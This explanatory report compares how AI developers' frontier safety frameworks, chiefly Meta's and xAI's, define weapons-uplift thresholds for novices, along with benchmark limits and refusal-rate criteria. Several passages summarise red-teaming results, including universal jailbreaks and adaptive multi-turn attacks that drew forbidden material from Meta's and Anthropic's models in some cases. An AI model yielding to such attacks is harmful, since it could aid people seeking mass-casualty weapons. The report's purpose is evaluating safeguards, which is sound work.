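# Novice uplift in the frontier AI frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

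## What did companies promise in Seoul, and what is a novice-uplift tier?

Novice uplift is the help that an AI model gives a person without expert training, beyond what that person could achieve without it. The term is used mostly in discussions of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a lack of skill is one of the things that stop would-be attackers. AI developers use it to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their published policies on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards are called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These three published first, between September 2023 and May 2024. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by a set deadline, followed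 from February 2025 on.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories were the seven companies above and Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

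The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds at which those risks, unless mitigated, would become intolerable. It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples of situations it would regard as intolerable, and check whether a model had crossed a threshold or was approaching one. It also promised to state in advance what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. It would continue development and deployment only if the remaining risk stayed below the threshold, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could achieve that. The signatories agreed to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

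The Seoul commitments left much to each company's discretion. A note lets companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. The text does not prescribe an actor, a metric or a weapons tier, so signatories did not have to mention novices or say how much help to a weapon-maker would be too much.

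The resulting frameworks vary. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. Cohere's framework focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR lists no weapons threat among the risks the framework covers.

### Kinds of threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why most developers had chosen to base their thresholds on capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of these companies belong, published it a few days before the Paris summit. In principle, a company could set a limit on risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But frontier AI lacks the long record of accidents that makes such calculations possible in aviation. The computing power used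 in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous and a large model may be harmless. Capability thresholds are a compromise between limits on risk and limits on computing power.

The frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon call for a slightly different list.

- A capability threshold rests on what a model can do or help someone do.
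- An outcome-based threshold starts from a named catastrophe and rests on how far the model contributes to it.
- A benchmark-anchored criterion is a score on a named test.
- A refusal criterion is the share of restricted requests that the system may answer with its safeguards switched on.

These types of threshold differ in whether they can refer to a novice. A capability threshold can mention one directly ("help a person with basic training to do X"), and an outcome-based threshold can include one in its description of how the catastrophe happens. A test score or a refusal rate doesn't mention a person, though the company may have had one in mind when it chose the number. A refusal criterion also doesn't measure dangerous knowledge, because a model that knows a great deal about pathogens can meet it as long as the safeguards hold.

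### The six parts of a novice-uplift tier

A novice-uplift tier is a level of weapons risk that a company defines by the help a model gives a novice. Two companies can both use the word "novice" and still commit to different things, because the word is only one part of the definition. To compare their tiers, a reader needs to know who receives the help, with which weapon, how much help counts, against which baseline, how much of the pathway to an attack the help must cover, and what the company must do once a model reaches the tier.

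The person usually has some technical training. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the tier concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, which is narrower in one respect, since a degree in civil engineering would presumably not count. People who know more at the outset need less help from a model to succeed, so a tier written around graduates should apply earlier than one written around people with no training.

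The main distinction between weapons is whether the agent is known or novel. Novice tiers cover known agents, because designing new ones takes specialists. Companies differ on whether to include nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, that it concentrates on biology and chemistry because much of the nuclear information is classified and an attacker would still need fissile material and specialized equipment.

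The amount of help is the vaguest part. Anthropic uses "significantly" and OpenAI uses "meaningful", but neither company gives a number. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results without either misreading the policy.

The baseline is the set of tools and information that the person is assumed to have anyway. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, which has a large effect on the measured uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, 4% with the models already on the market, and 5% with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points over the fixed baseline but only one over the existing models. A developer that always compared its new model with the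 last one could therefore raise the novice's chance in many small steps without ever crossing a threshold.

An attack has several stages: acquiring the agent, producing it, putting it into a usable form and releasing it. A company may count help with any one stage, or it may require that the model make the whole pathway achievable, called end-to-end enablement. End-to-end enablement is a much higher bar, since a novice who receives excellent advice on production may still fail at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also notes that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and the company places barriers along that chain as a defence.

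The last part is the duty a company takes on, which may be to withhold the model until safeguards are ready, to maintain existing safeguards, or to hold an internal review. The review can also soften a strict baseline. Google's baseline excludes other AI models, but when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.

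The table applies the six parts to the lowest weapons tier of each of the three leading developers, which is the lowest level of weapons risk at which the company requires extra safeguards. It uses each company's most recent wording, which dates from July 2026 for Anthropic, April 2026 for Google, and April 2025 for OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

| Part of the tier | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
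|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Low to medium resourced actors |
| Weapon | Chemical or biological, not novel, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Known biological or chemical threats | Any CBRN threat |
| How much help | Significant help | Meaningful counterfactual assistance | Enough for a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
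| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Pathway | Creating or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Creating the threat | Company's own reference scenarios, covering development, preparation or execution |
| Duty | Maintain or improve existing protections | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Safeguards, then internal approval of the remaining risk before external release |

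### Why start with novices?

There are far more novices than experts, so a model that lets anyone with an undergraduate degree obtain a weapon adds many more possible attackers than one that makes a few specialists faster. Anthropic similarly says in the notes to its May 2025 revision that the threat it has in mind involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. They would more probably gain that access through a universal jailbreak, which broadly defeats a model's safeguards, than by stealing the model.

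Experts can use a weaker model than novices can, because they can spot its mistakes and fill in what it omits, so "lowest" does not mean that novices are the first people a model can help. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, reached only the "medium" level of the company's scale at the time. METR recounts that it reached that level because it could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats. Some months later, OpenAI judged that its deep research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. A novice tier thus allows some help to experts. The OpenAI document for regulators makes this explicit by placing minor uplift to experts in Tier 1 and novices in Tier 2.

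### How the three leading developers changed their wording

When Anthropic signed in Seoul, it was working under the first version of its policy, from September 2023. That version required stronger safeguards for a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a world without language models, but it did not specify an attacker. The October 2024 rewrite added a person with a basic technical background to the definition, and version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, keeps that wording but no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For this tier, it plans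 to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting of users who want an exemption, and controls against theft of the model.

In May 2024 OpenAI's framework was a beta version, published the previous December (OpenAI, 2023). Its "high" level was the lowest at which a model could not be released without further mitigation. It covered models that would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a CBRN threat, and models that would let an expert develop a novel one. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the High level to the novice alone, limited it to biological and chemical threats, and added the 2021 baseline. The framework may soon change again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that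 the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. OpenAI cited cyberattack capabilities and the control of its own models during training as its reasons, and did not mention the biological threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified a new model under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update.

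Google DeepMind published its first framework on May 17, 2024, days before the summit, and its lowest biological threshold was the most explicit of the three. It covered "amateur enablement," meaning a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced the non-expert with "low to medium resourced actors." Version 3.1, of April 17, 2026, keeps that phrase and adds a lower tier, called a Tracked Capability Level, for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches this lower tier needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. The higher tier also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

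So one of the three has moved away from the novice, at least in its wording. Skill and resources often go together, but not always. A trained microbiologist working alone on a small budget is low-resourced but not a novice, while a wealthy group with no scientists has resources but lacks skill. Google's glossary does not specify whether "resourced" includes expertise, so it is hard to tell how much the change matters in practice. Anthropic uses both kinds of description. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, summarises the same threat by referring to individuals or small groups "with limited resources", although the policy itself still describes them by their education.

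Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that kept novices in their tier definitions, now apply the tier to current models. Anthropic already had Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, under the stronger protections. In July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the cheapest. This does not show that a novice could build a weapon with Luna, because OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had reached it but could not rule it out.

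## How much must a model help a low-skill actor before Meta's threshold is crossed?

Meta's framework mentions low-skill attackers but does not give them a separate tier. Meta (2025) published the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, on February 3, 2025. Its thresholds were based on catastrophic outcomes, one of which was the spread of weapons to people with little skill. Meta would withhold a model that gave such people "significant uplift" towards an attack, and would stop developing one that let them complete an attack scenario they could not complete without it. In April 2026 Meta adopted a new main standard, under which a model need only be a material factor in a scenario to cross the threshold, and relaxed the consequences of crossing it.

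### Catastrophes, scenarios and capabilities

Meta started from a set of catastrophic outcomes and, for each one, wrote threat scenarios describing how given actors could bring it about. It then listed the enabling capabilities a model would need to make each scenario work, such as PhD-level proficiency in a particular specialty.

An outcome had to meet four criteria to enter the framework. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale, and either immediate or beyond any feasible remedy. The outcome also had to be "net new," meaning nobody could yet achieve it as described with existing tools and resources. The description includes the scale, the cost and the actor, so an existing weapon can still count as net new if the actor described could not previously make it.

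CB 1 is the outcome in Meta's 2025 framework that comes closest to a novice tier. It concerns the spread of "known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons for low and moderate skill actors." The framework's two other chemical and biological outcomes involve high-skilled actors.

| Outcome | Actor | Weapon | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB 1 | Low and moderate skill | Known, medium-impact, biological and chemical | Small cells gain the scientific and operational ability to do complex work; small cells consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols |
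| CB 2 | High skill | High-impact, biological, equivalent to known agents | A well-resourced group obtains an agent and scales up production; such a group upgrades a medium-impact agent |
| CB 3 | High skill | High-impact, biological, with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources speeds up the development of a novel agent |

Meta did not define low, moderate or high skill, but the capabilities it listed under CB 1 give some idea of whom it meant. A model would have to supply graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, expertise in the specialty that the weapon requires, and summaries of technical material for non-experts. Someone who needs all this help probably has an undergraduate education at most, which is close to the novice in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Including actors of "moderate skill" widens the group to people with more expertise, though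 how much more is unknown.

Meta's risk levels are separate from the scenarios' numbering from 1 to 3. Meta could rate a model moderate, high or critical on any of the five scenarios in the table, so helping a low-skill actor was one of several ways for a model to reach a given level. For example, a model might greatly help specialists to produce a high-impact agent but give answers too technical for an untrained reader to follow. It would be high risk because of CB 2 even though it did nothing for the people in CB 1, and Meta would withhold it.

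### Moderate, high and critical in 2025

Meta rated a model's risk as moderate if the model would not provide significant uplift towards any scenario, and could then release it. It rated the risk as high if the model would provide significant uplift but would not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta described significant uplift as a significant improvement on key capabilities or tasks needed for a catastrophe. It would not release a high-risk model outside the company, and would limit access to a core research team while it worked on safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. High was therefore the lowest tier at which weapons risks restricted a model's release.

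Meta classed a model as critical, and would stop developing it, if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and added that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model." A critical model therefore had to enable a scenario from end to end. Amazon's phrase "reliably produce and deploy" also describes a whole pathway. Meta's high level, which already barred release, required much less help to a novice. This can be easy to miss because Meta used "uniquely enable" throughout the document to describe its thresholds in general.

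Meta would first test whether a model had all the enabling capabilities it had listed for a scenario, and whether the model was good enough at them. If so, further tests would establish whether the model could enable the scenario. Meta called the first check an "absence validation test" because it was meant to rule out models that lacked an essential capability and so could not enable the scenario. To distinguish high from moderate, Meta would look more closely at models that stood out from similar ones, and might run uplift studies. It set no number for either judgment because it considered the science of evaluation not yet robust enough. Experts would deliberate, and senior managers would approve the final assessment.

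A critical rating could be temporary. Each scenario described only an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model might enable the scenario while another obstacle still blocked the attacker. Meta would pause development and look for such obstacles. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then "move to the High threshold." If it found none, it would keep development paused until it had adequate safeguards.

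An example with invented numbers shows how these rules fit together. A small, untrained cell must clear five obstacles to carry out an attack. Without the model, it has a 30% chance of clearing each of the first four and a 2% chance of clearing the last, for an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.016%. The model raises the chance at each of the first four obstacles to 90% but doesn't change the chance at the last. The cell's overall chance rises to about 1.3%, 81 times what it was without the model.

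If the threat scenario covers all five obstacles, the model does not enable it and so is not critical risk, because a cell that reaches the last obstacle still fails 98% of the time. But the model greatly improves performance on four key tasks, so it is high risk and Meta could not release it. If the scenario covers only the first four obstacles, the cell's chance of completing it rises from under 1% to 66%, and Meta could well conclude that the model uniquely enables it. Meta would then pause development, identify the fifth obstacle and write a scenario that includes it, which would return the model to high risk. Only a model that also removed the last obstacle would stay at critical risk.

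An end-to-end test mostly doesn't account for how many people might try. If a thousand such cells made an attempt, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.16 to 13, though each attempt would still be unlikely to succeed. The high level covered this kind of risk, unlike the critical level.

### Objections to the 2025 thresholds

Three days after Meta published its framework, the Center for AI Policy, an American group that was calling for binding safety evaluations, responded with *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The center asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model could enable it too, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon anyway.

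The question about experts has a reasonable answer, because CB 1 is about low and moderate skill actors, and experts' ability to make a weapon does not put it within those actors' reach. The question about other models is harder for Meta. If a scenario qualifies only if it would not occur without "this particular model," then a scenario that a rival's model also makes possible doesn't qualify, so two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither model would be critical.

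The high level had a similar weakness. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models." That baseline rises with every stronger model, so many small increases in uplift could add up to a large one that only a comparison with a fixed baseline would show.

The Center for AI Policy also objected to the test's requirement that a model have all the enabling capabilities, because a model that helped with only one important step would escape some of the safeguards. This is correct for the critical level. For instance, one of the CB 1 scenarios called for a model that could both reproduce complete laboratory protocols and interpret scientific data such as images, so a model that was excellent at protocols but poor at data would not meet the test. The objection is weaker for the high level, whose definition includes significant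 help with key tasks. Still, a model that did not meet the initial test might never receive the closer study that would reveal such help.

The line between high and critical also has a logical problem. The net-new criterion allows a scenario to specify a cost, and almost any useful help makes an attack cheaper. The anthrax attacks of 2001 showed that biological attacks were already possible, but a model that reduces their cost makes them possible on a smaller budget, and in that sense it uniquely enables them. On this reading, any model that provides significant uplift would be critical, and almost none would be high.

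How far this argument succeeds depends on the wording of each scenario. The CB 1 scenarios specify skill but no budget or deadline, so a model can help a low-skill cell considerably without enabling it to finish the work. The argument is stronger for the CB 3 scenario, which consists of a group speeding up the development of a novel agent, because a model that provides significant uplift to that group has already enabled the scenario.

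Meta started from outcomes because the same capability can serve good and bad ends. It wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model because of one capability, and holding back models that posed no catastrophic risk. It also expected outcomes to change less than capabilities, and expected a short list of catastrophes to keep its efforts on the most urgent ones. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the announcement accompanying the framework, called open-source AI essential to American economic leadership and national security. Meta was then releasing the weights of its main models, the files needed to run or modify them. A company that releases weights cannot restore a safeguard that a user has removed, so a low threshold would have restricted Meta more than companies that keep their models on their own servers.

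The outcomes did prove durable. Meta changed only one word of CB 1 in the next revision, from "biological *and* chemical weapons" to "biological *or* chemical weapons." The scenarios and thresholds around it changed much more.

### The revision of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, is version 2.0 of the document. The main question is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in an outcome. The table compares the levels in the two versions.

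| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift. Release. | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Deploy. |
| High | Significant uplift, but no scenario enabled. Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
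| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. |

Meta says in its change log that "substantially contribute" replaces "uniquely enable" at both the high and the critical level. This is accurate for the critical level, which a model can now reach during development without uniquely enabling anything. It exaggerates the change to the high level, because the 2025 definition of high never required unique enablement. The wording there changed from "significant uplift" to "a material factor," and Meta quantifies neither phrase. The word "could" may matter more, because Meta previously had to find that a model provided uplift and now has to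 find only that it could contribute.

Several less prominent changes also make it easier for a model to trigger safeguards. Meta no longer requires all enabling capabilities to be present before it investigates further. It describes its initial tests as sensitive detectors, and a model that performs well enough on them goes on to more specific tests, which may include uplift studies or attempts by experts to extract dangerous help. Meta has also removed the procedure for moving a model from critical back to high by finding another obstacle and rewriting the framework.

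Meta also changed the baseline in the net-new criterion. An outcome now qualifies if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI." Under the old wording, CB 1 would have stopped being net new once a public model made it achievable. Meta had reserved the right to remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, so it could then have dropped CB 1, and with it novices, from the list. The new wording prevents this. However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group existing AI models, so a study that followed the definition could show little uplift even if the model let people do far more than they could without AI.

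The revision also rewrote the low-skill scenarios. In 2025, one of them required small cells to "consistently execute" complex protocols in a wet lab, where people handle living organisms and chemicals. A model can explain a protocol, but only an experiment with real people shows whether they can carry it out. In the new scenario, small cells acquire capabilities that increase the potential impact of otherwise low-impact attacks. The other scenario used to require both scientific and operational ability and now requires only the former. A model can therefore count as helping a low-skill actor if it makes a crude attack worse, even if the actor never learns to work reliably in a laboratory. This lowers the bar considerably, although Meta has much discretion over what counts as "low-impact".

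Meta's 2026 version loosens the consequences of crossing a threshold. "Stop development" is now "Develop with Mitigations," and "Do not release" is now "Deploy with mitigations." The change is somewhat smaller than these labels suggest, because under the 2025 version Meta was also supposed to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk, and it could release moderate-risk models. But release with safeguards is now the expected result of a high rating, whereas before it was an exception that Meta had to work towards. The rules on access are clearly weaker. In 2025 Meta restricted high-risk models to a core research team and critical-risk ones to a small number of experts. The 2026 version calls for "heightened access controls" at both levels without specifying who may have access.

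On balance, more models will reach the high level, and more of those that do will be released to the public. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the level and decide on deployment. Their decision depends heavily on whether the safeguards work, which mattered less when a high rating kept a model inside the company.

### When are the safeguards good enough?

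As an example of its standard, Meta says a safeguarded system should refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test of whether models decline dangerous questions about biology. The system should still do so for at least 40% of the prompts under each attack in a typical set of attempts to bypass the safeguards. Meta may raise these numbers for more capable models or riskier deployments.

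The percentages of safe answers required to pass are low. The version of BioTIER that Meta used has 501 prompts on dangerous topics, so a system could give unsafe answers to about 100 of them and still pass, or about 300 when under attack. The percentages also count all prompts equally, although one answer that removes an attacker's main obstacle may help the attacker more than many that supply background.

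*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a paper from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes a later version of the test. SecureBio had 15 specialists with doctoral-level expertise write 542 prompts by hand. Models should refuse 249 of these for everyone, and another 149 for everyone except verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, and models should answer them. Meta's criterion doesn't test whether models answer harmless questions, so a system that refused every question about biology would pass.

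SecureBio tested 52 models from ten major developers. Refusal rates for dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. The best open-weight model refused less than half, well short of Meta's 80% criterion. That criterion would therefore be a serious obstacle to releasing the weights of a model that Meta had rated high, even before anyone tried to remove the safeguards.

Scores also change after release, so a result from launch day can soon be out of date. Within three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rise by almost 30% because Google had added a new layer of safeguards. Refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell over the same period. SecureBio had not yet added tests of resistance to attacks, so the 40% part of the criterion depends on attacks that Meta chooses itself and has promised to list and justify in its reports.

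### How Meta rated its 2026 models

In a post on April 8, 2026, Meta promised to publish reports that would explain its risk assessments and deployment decisions and admit where its tests had fallen short. On April 28 it published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the model behind its assistant, Meta AI. Meta rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, and released it on that basis. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to one or more scenarios if released without safeguards, but it did not conclude that a novice could make a weapon with it.

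Some of the evidence came from general tests of scientific skill. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with practical problems in virology experiments. Human experts scored well below that, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same. Meta acknowledged that such tests are hard to interpret, because legitimate researchers need the same skills and nobody knows what score would make a difference to an attacker.

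Meta therefore worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks that represent bottlenecks, where would-be attackers tend to get stuck. Fifteen tasks concerned chemical threats, 16 biological threats and 13 the operational side of an attack, such as planning and secrecy. Meta called a model's responses "possibly enabling" if they earned on average at least 50% of the points in the experts' scoring guide for the task, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%. A version of Muse Spark trained without most of its safety measures scored at least 50% on 30 tasks: 10 chemical, 8 biological and 12 operational. This version had no access to tools or the internet, so the deployed system might do better.

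The strongest of three open-weight models that Meta tested for comparison reached the mark on 29 tasks, nearly tying with Muse Spark. Under the 2025 framework, it would have been hard to describe a model that performs about as well as one anybody can download as uniquely enabling, or even as providing significant uplift over existing AI models. Under the 2026 framework, a comparable model's existence is no reason for a lower rating. The revision may well have made the difference between a moderate and a high rating for Muse Spark, in which case the new wording led Meta to be more cautious.

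It is unclear how much the rating depended on help to low-skill actors. Meta treated all the bottleneck tasks as relevant to both CB 1 and CB 2 and concluded only that the model might contribute to at least one scenario, so help to high-skilled actors could have been enough. The chemical and biological part of the report contains no uplift study, and so no direct measurement of what people with little training could achieve. The report also describes CB 1 as covering "low/medium-impact" weapons, which is broader than the framework's "medium-impact".

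With its safeguards on, Meta AI refused 98.0% of the BioTIER prompts and 99.4% of those in an internal test on chemical weapons. Under five types of attack that followed fixed templates, its lowest refusal rate on BioTIER was 92.6%, more than twice what the framework requires. In another of Meta's tests in the report, attackers that adapted to the model's replies over several turns obtained forbidden material from Muse Spark in 44.6% of cases and from Claude Opus 4.6 in 31.7%. That test covered prohibited requests in general and did not include the extra safeguards in Meta AI, so it doesn't measure protection against weapons requests. But it suggests that testing with fixed templates is a weak substitute for testing with a determined attacker. Meta says it plans to investigate adaptive attacks on weapons requests too, and that it monitors users for persistent misuse.

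Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers another model in the Meta AI chat interface. Meta again rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower." The model refused 95.4% of the BioTIER prompts, slightly fewer than Muse Spark.

The next release, Muse Spark 1.1, was more exposed because outside developers can connect it to their own tools and write their own instructions for it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 9, 2026) keeps the high rating under CB 1 and CB 2 before safeguards and the "moderate or lower" rating after them. The deployed system refused 97.7% of the BioTIER prompts, and 96.8% under attack. For prohibited requests in general, adaptive attacks, a weakness of the first model, succeeded only 0.5% of the time.

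Meta gave less attention to CB 3, the development of novel agents by high-skilled actors. In April, it wrote that Muse Spark might pose similar risks under CB 3 and that it would assess them fully when a future deployment made this necessary. It added that the model's skill with computational biology tools would matter most where users could connect the model to such tools directly. Muse Spark 1.1 allowed this, and its average score on a set of tasks involving these tools rose from 39.2 to 55.2. Meta still stated its high rating only for CB 1 and CB 2. It has therefore given more attention to low-skill actors than its framework strictly requires, since each of the three outcomes can trigger the same level.

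Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on October 12, introduces Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. Meta's framework applies to any model at least as advanced as one Meta has already rated high, and it requires a preparedness report for each such release. Meta was still using version 2.0 of the framework in July, when it assessed Muse Spark 1.1. Meta has promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, so the next version is due by April 2027.

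## Why did xAI use test scores instead of naming a novice, and what became of its numbers?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, published four versions of its framework between February 2025 and June 2026. None of them has a weapons threshold that names a novice. The first version, a draft, proposed limits on Grok's scores in existing tests of biological and cyber knowledge. xAI wanted to measure Grok's safety "transparently" and did not discuss the alternative of describing an attacker. The limits were placeholders, and the company never finalized them. In August 2025 it adopted a different kind of number, a limit on the share of restricted questions that Grok may answer. That number does not appear in the main text of the version that took effect on June 30, 2026.

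The company has also changed its name. By July 2026 it was doing business as SpaceXAI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, use the name SpaceXSI.

### The limits in the draft

xAI's February 2025 draft applied only to AI systems that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI planned to update it within three months. The draft focused on requests carrying a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI wrote that advanced models without safeguards "could lower the barrier to entry" for developing such weapons. This is at least partly a concern about novices, because a barrier to entry mostly keeps out people who lack skill, money or materials. But the draft's thresholds were scores on six tests, four of which concern biology, and did not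 refer to such people.

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which Meta also used for Muse Spark, come from dozens of expert virologists. According to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench web page that tracks models' results, a question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers knowledge that competent lab workers need and that is hard to find by searching the web.

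The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a model that answers them well probably has such knowledge too. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, includes questions on bioweapons and dual-use virology.

The other two biology tests use lab protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. One is ProtocolQA, which xAI chose from LAB-Bench, a set of tests on practical research tasks. The model gets a published protocol that someone has altered and has to say how to repair it. In BioLP-bench, the protocol contains one added mistake that would make it fail, along with some harmless changes, and the model has to find the mistake. xAI described BioLP-bench as open-ended in one part of the draft and as multiple-choice in another.

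For each test, the draft gave a threshold of "X%", with an example in brackets, and a reference score. The last column below adds Grok 4's later scores with its safeguards removed, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and, for ProtocolQA, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Example limit | Reference score | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists in their own subfields; 35.4% for the best models in January 2025 | 60% |
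| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 | 87% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% for human experts | 76% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert | 47% |

xAI did not explain how it arrived at the examples. On the three tests with a human reference score, the limit lies between about half and two-thirds of what experts achieve. One possible reading is that a model well below expert level can't supply a novice with the expertise he or she lacks. In that case the limits were novice thresholds in disguise. But they could equally have been round numbers that somebody typed in to fill the table.

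### Did the limits apply to the model or to the safeguarded system?

xAI's draft can be read as applying its test-score limits either to the bare model or to the system the public uses, with its safeguards on. xAI introduced the tests as measures of Grok's "dual-use capability", which is a property of the bare model, and of its "resistance to facilitating" violence, which depends on safeguards. Later, it counted the safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. This fits the second reading better, since a filter does not change the underlying model's capability.

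If the limits applied to the bare model, they would have been capability thresholds so low that xAI could hardly have released a competitive model. GPT-4 already scored well above the example limit for WMDP-Bio, and the best models of January 2025 scored more than twice the example limit for the Virology Capabilities Test.

If the limits applied to the safeguarded system, a refusal would presumably count as incorrect, and the score would mostly measure how often the system refused. Grok 4 answered 60% of the virology questions correctly without safeguards. To lower that to 15%, safeguards would have to block three-quarters of the questions it would otherwise get right. Ordinary virologists face the problems in these questions in their own labs, so Grok would become almost useless to them. But a model that knew little virology would meet the limit without refusing anything.

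Outsiders can check the score under only one of the two readings. They can run a public test on the system that xAI sells, but they can't switch off its safeguards, so they would have to take xAI's word for the model's score without them.

Even a clear limit would have allowed exceptions, because xAI left room to release a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risks on a particular test. It gave the example of a model that helps cyber defenders more than it helps attackers.

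### One in twenty

xAI did not publish the next version until August 20, 2025, about six months after the draft. By then it had released Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had done so without publishing any safety testing, although it had promised transparency about its risk assessments in Seoul. The draft would not have covered Grok 4 in any case. In a later disclosure, xAI (2025) dated the start of the model's training to about September 2024, and the draft excluded systems already in development. The Grok 4 model card has the same date as the new framework.

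In that framework, xAI (2025) still listed the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP and BioLP-bench among its tests but set no limits for them, and it no longer listed LAB-Bench. It also dropped the sentence that made the adequacy of safeguards depend on test scores, and said that the results "may" affect which safeguards it uses. The only threshold for biology and chemistry was for refusals. xAI would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in an internal test, which xAI had built with SecureBio and which also contained harmless queries.

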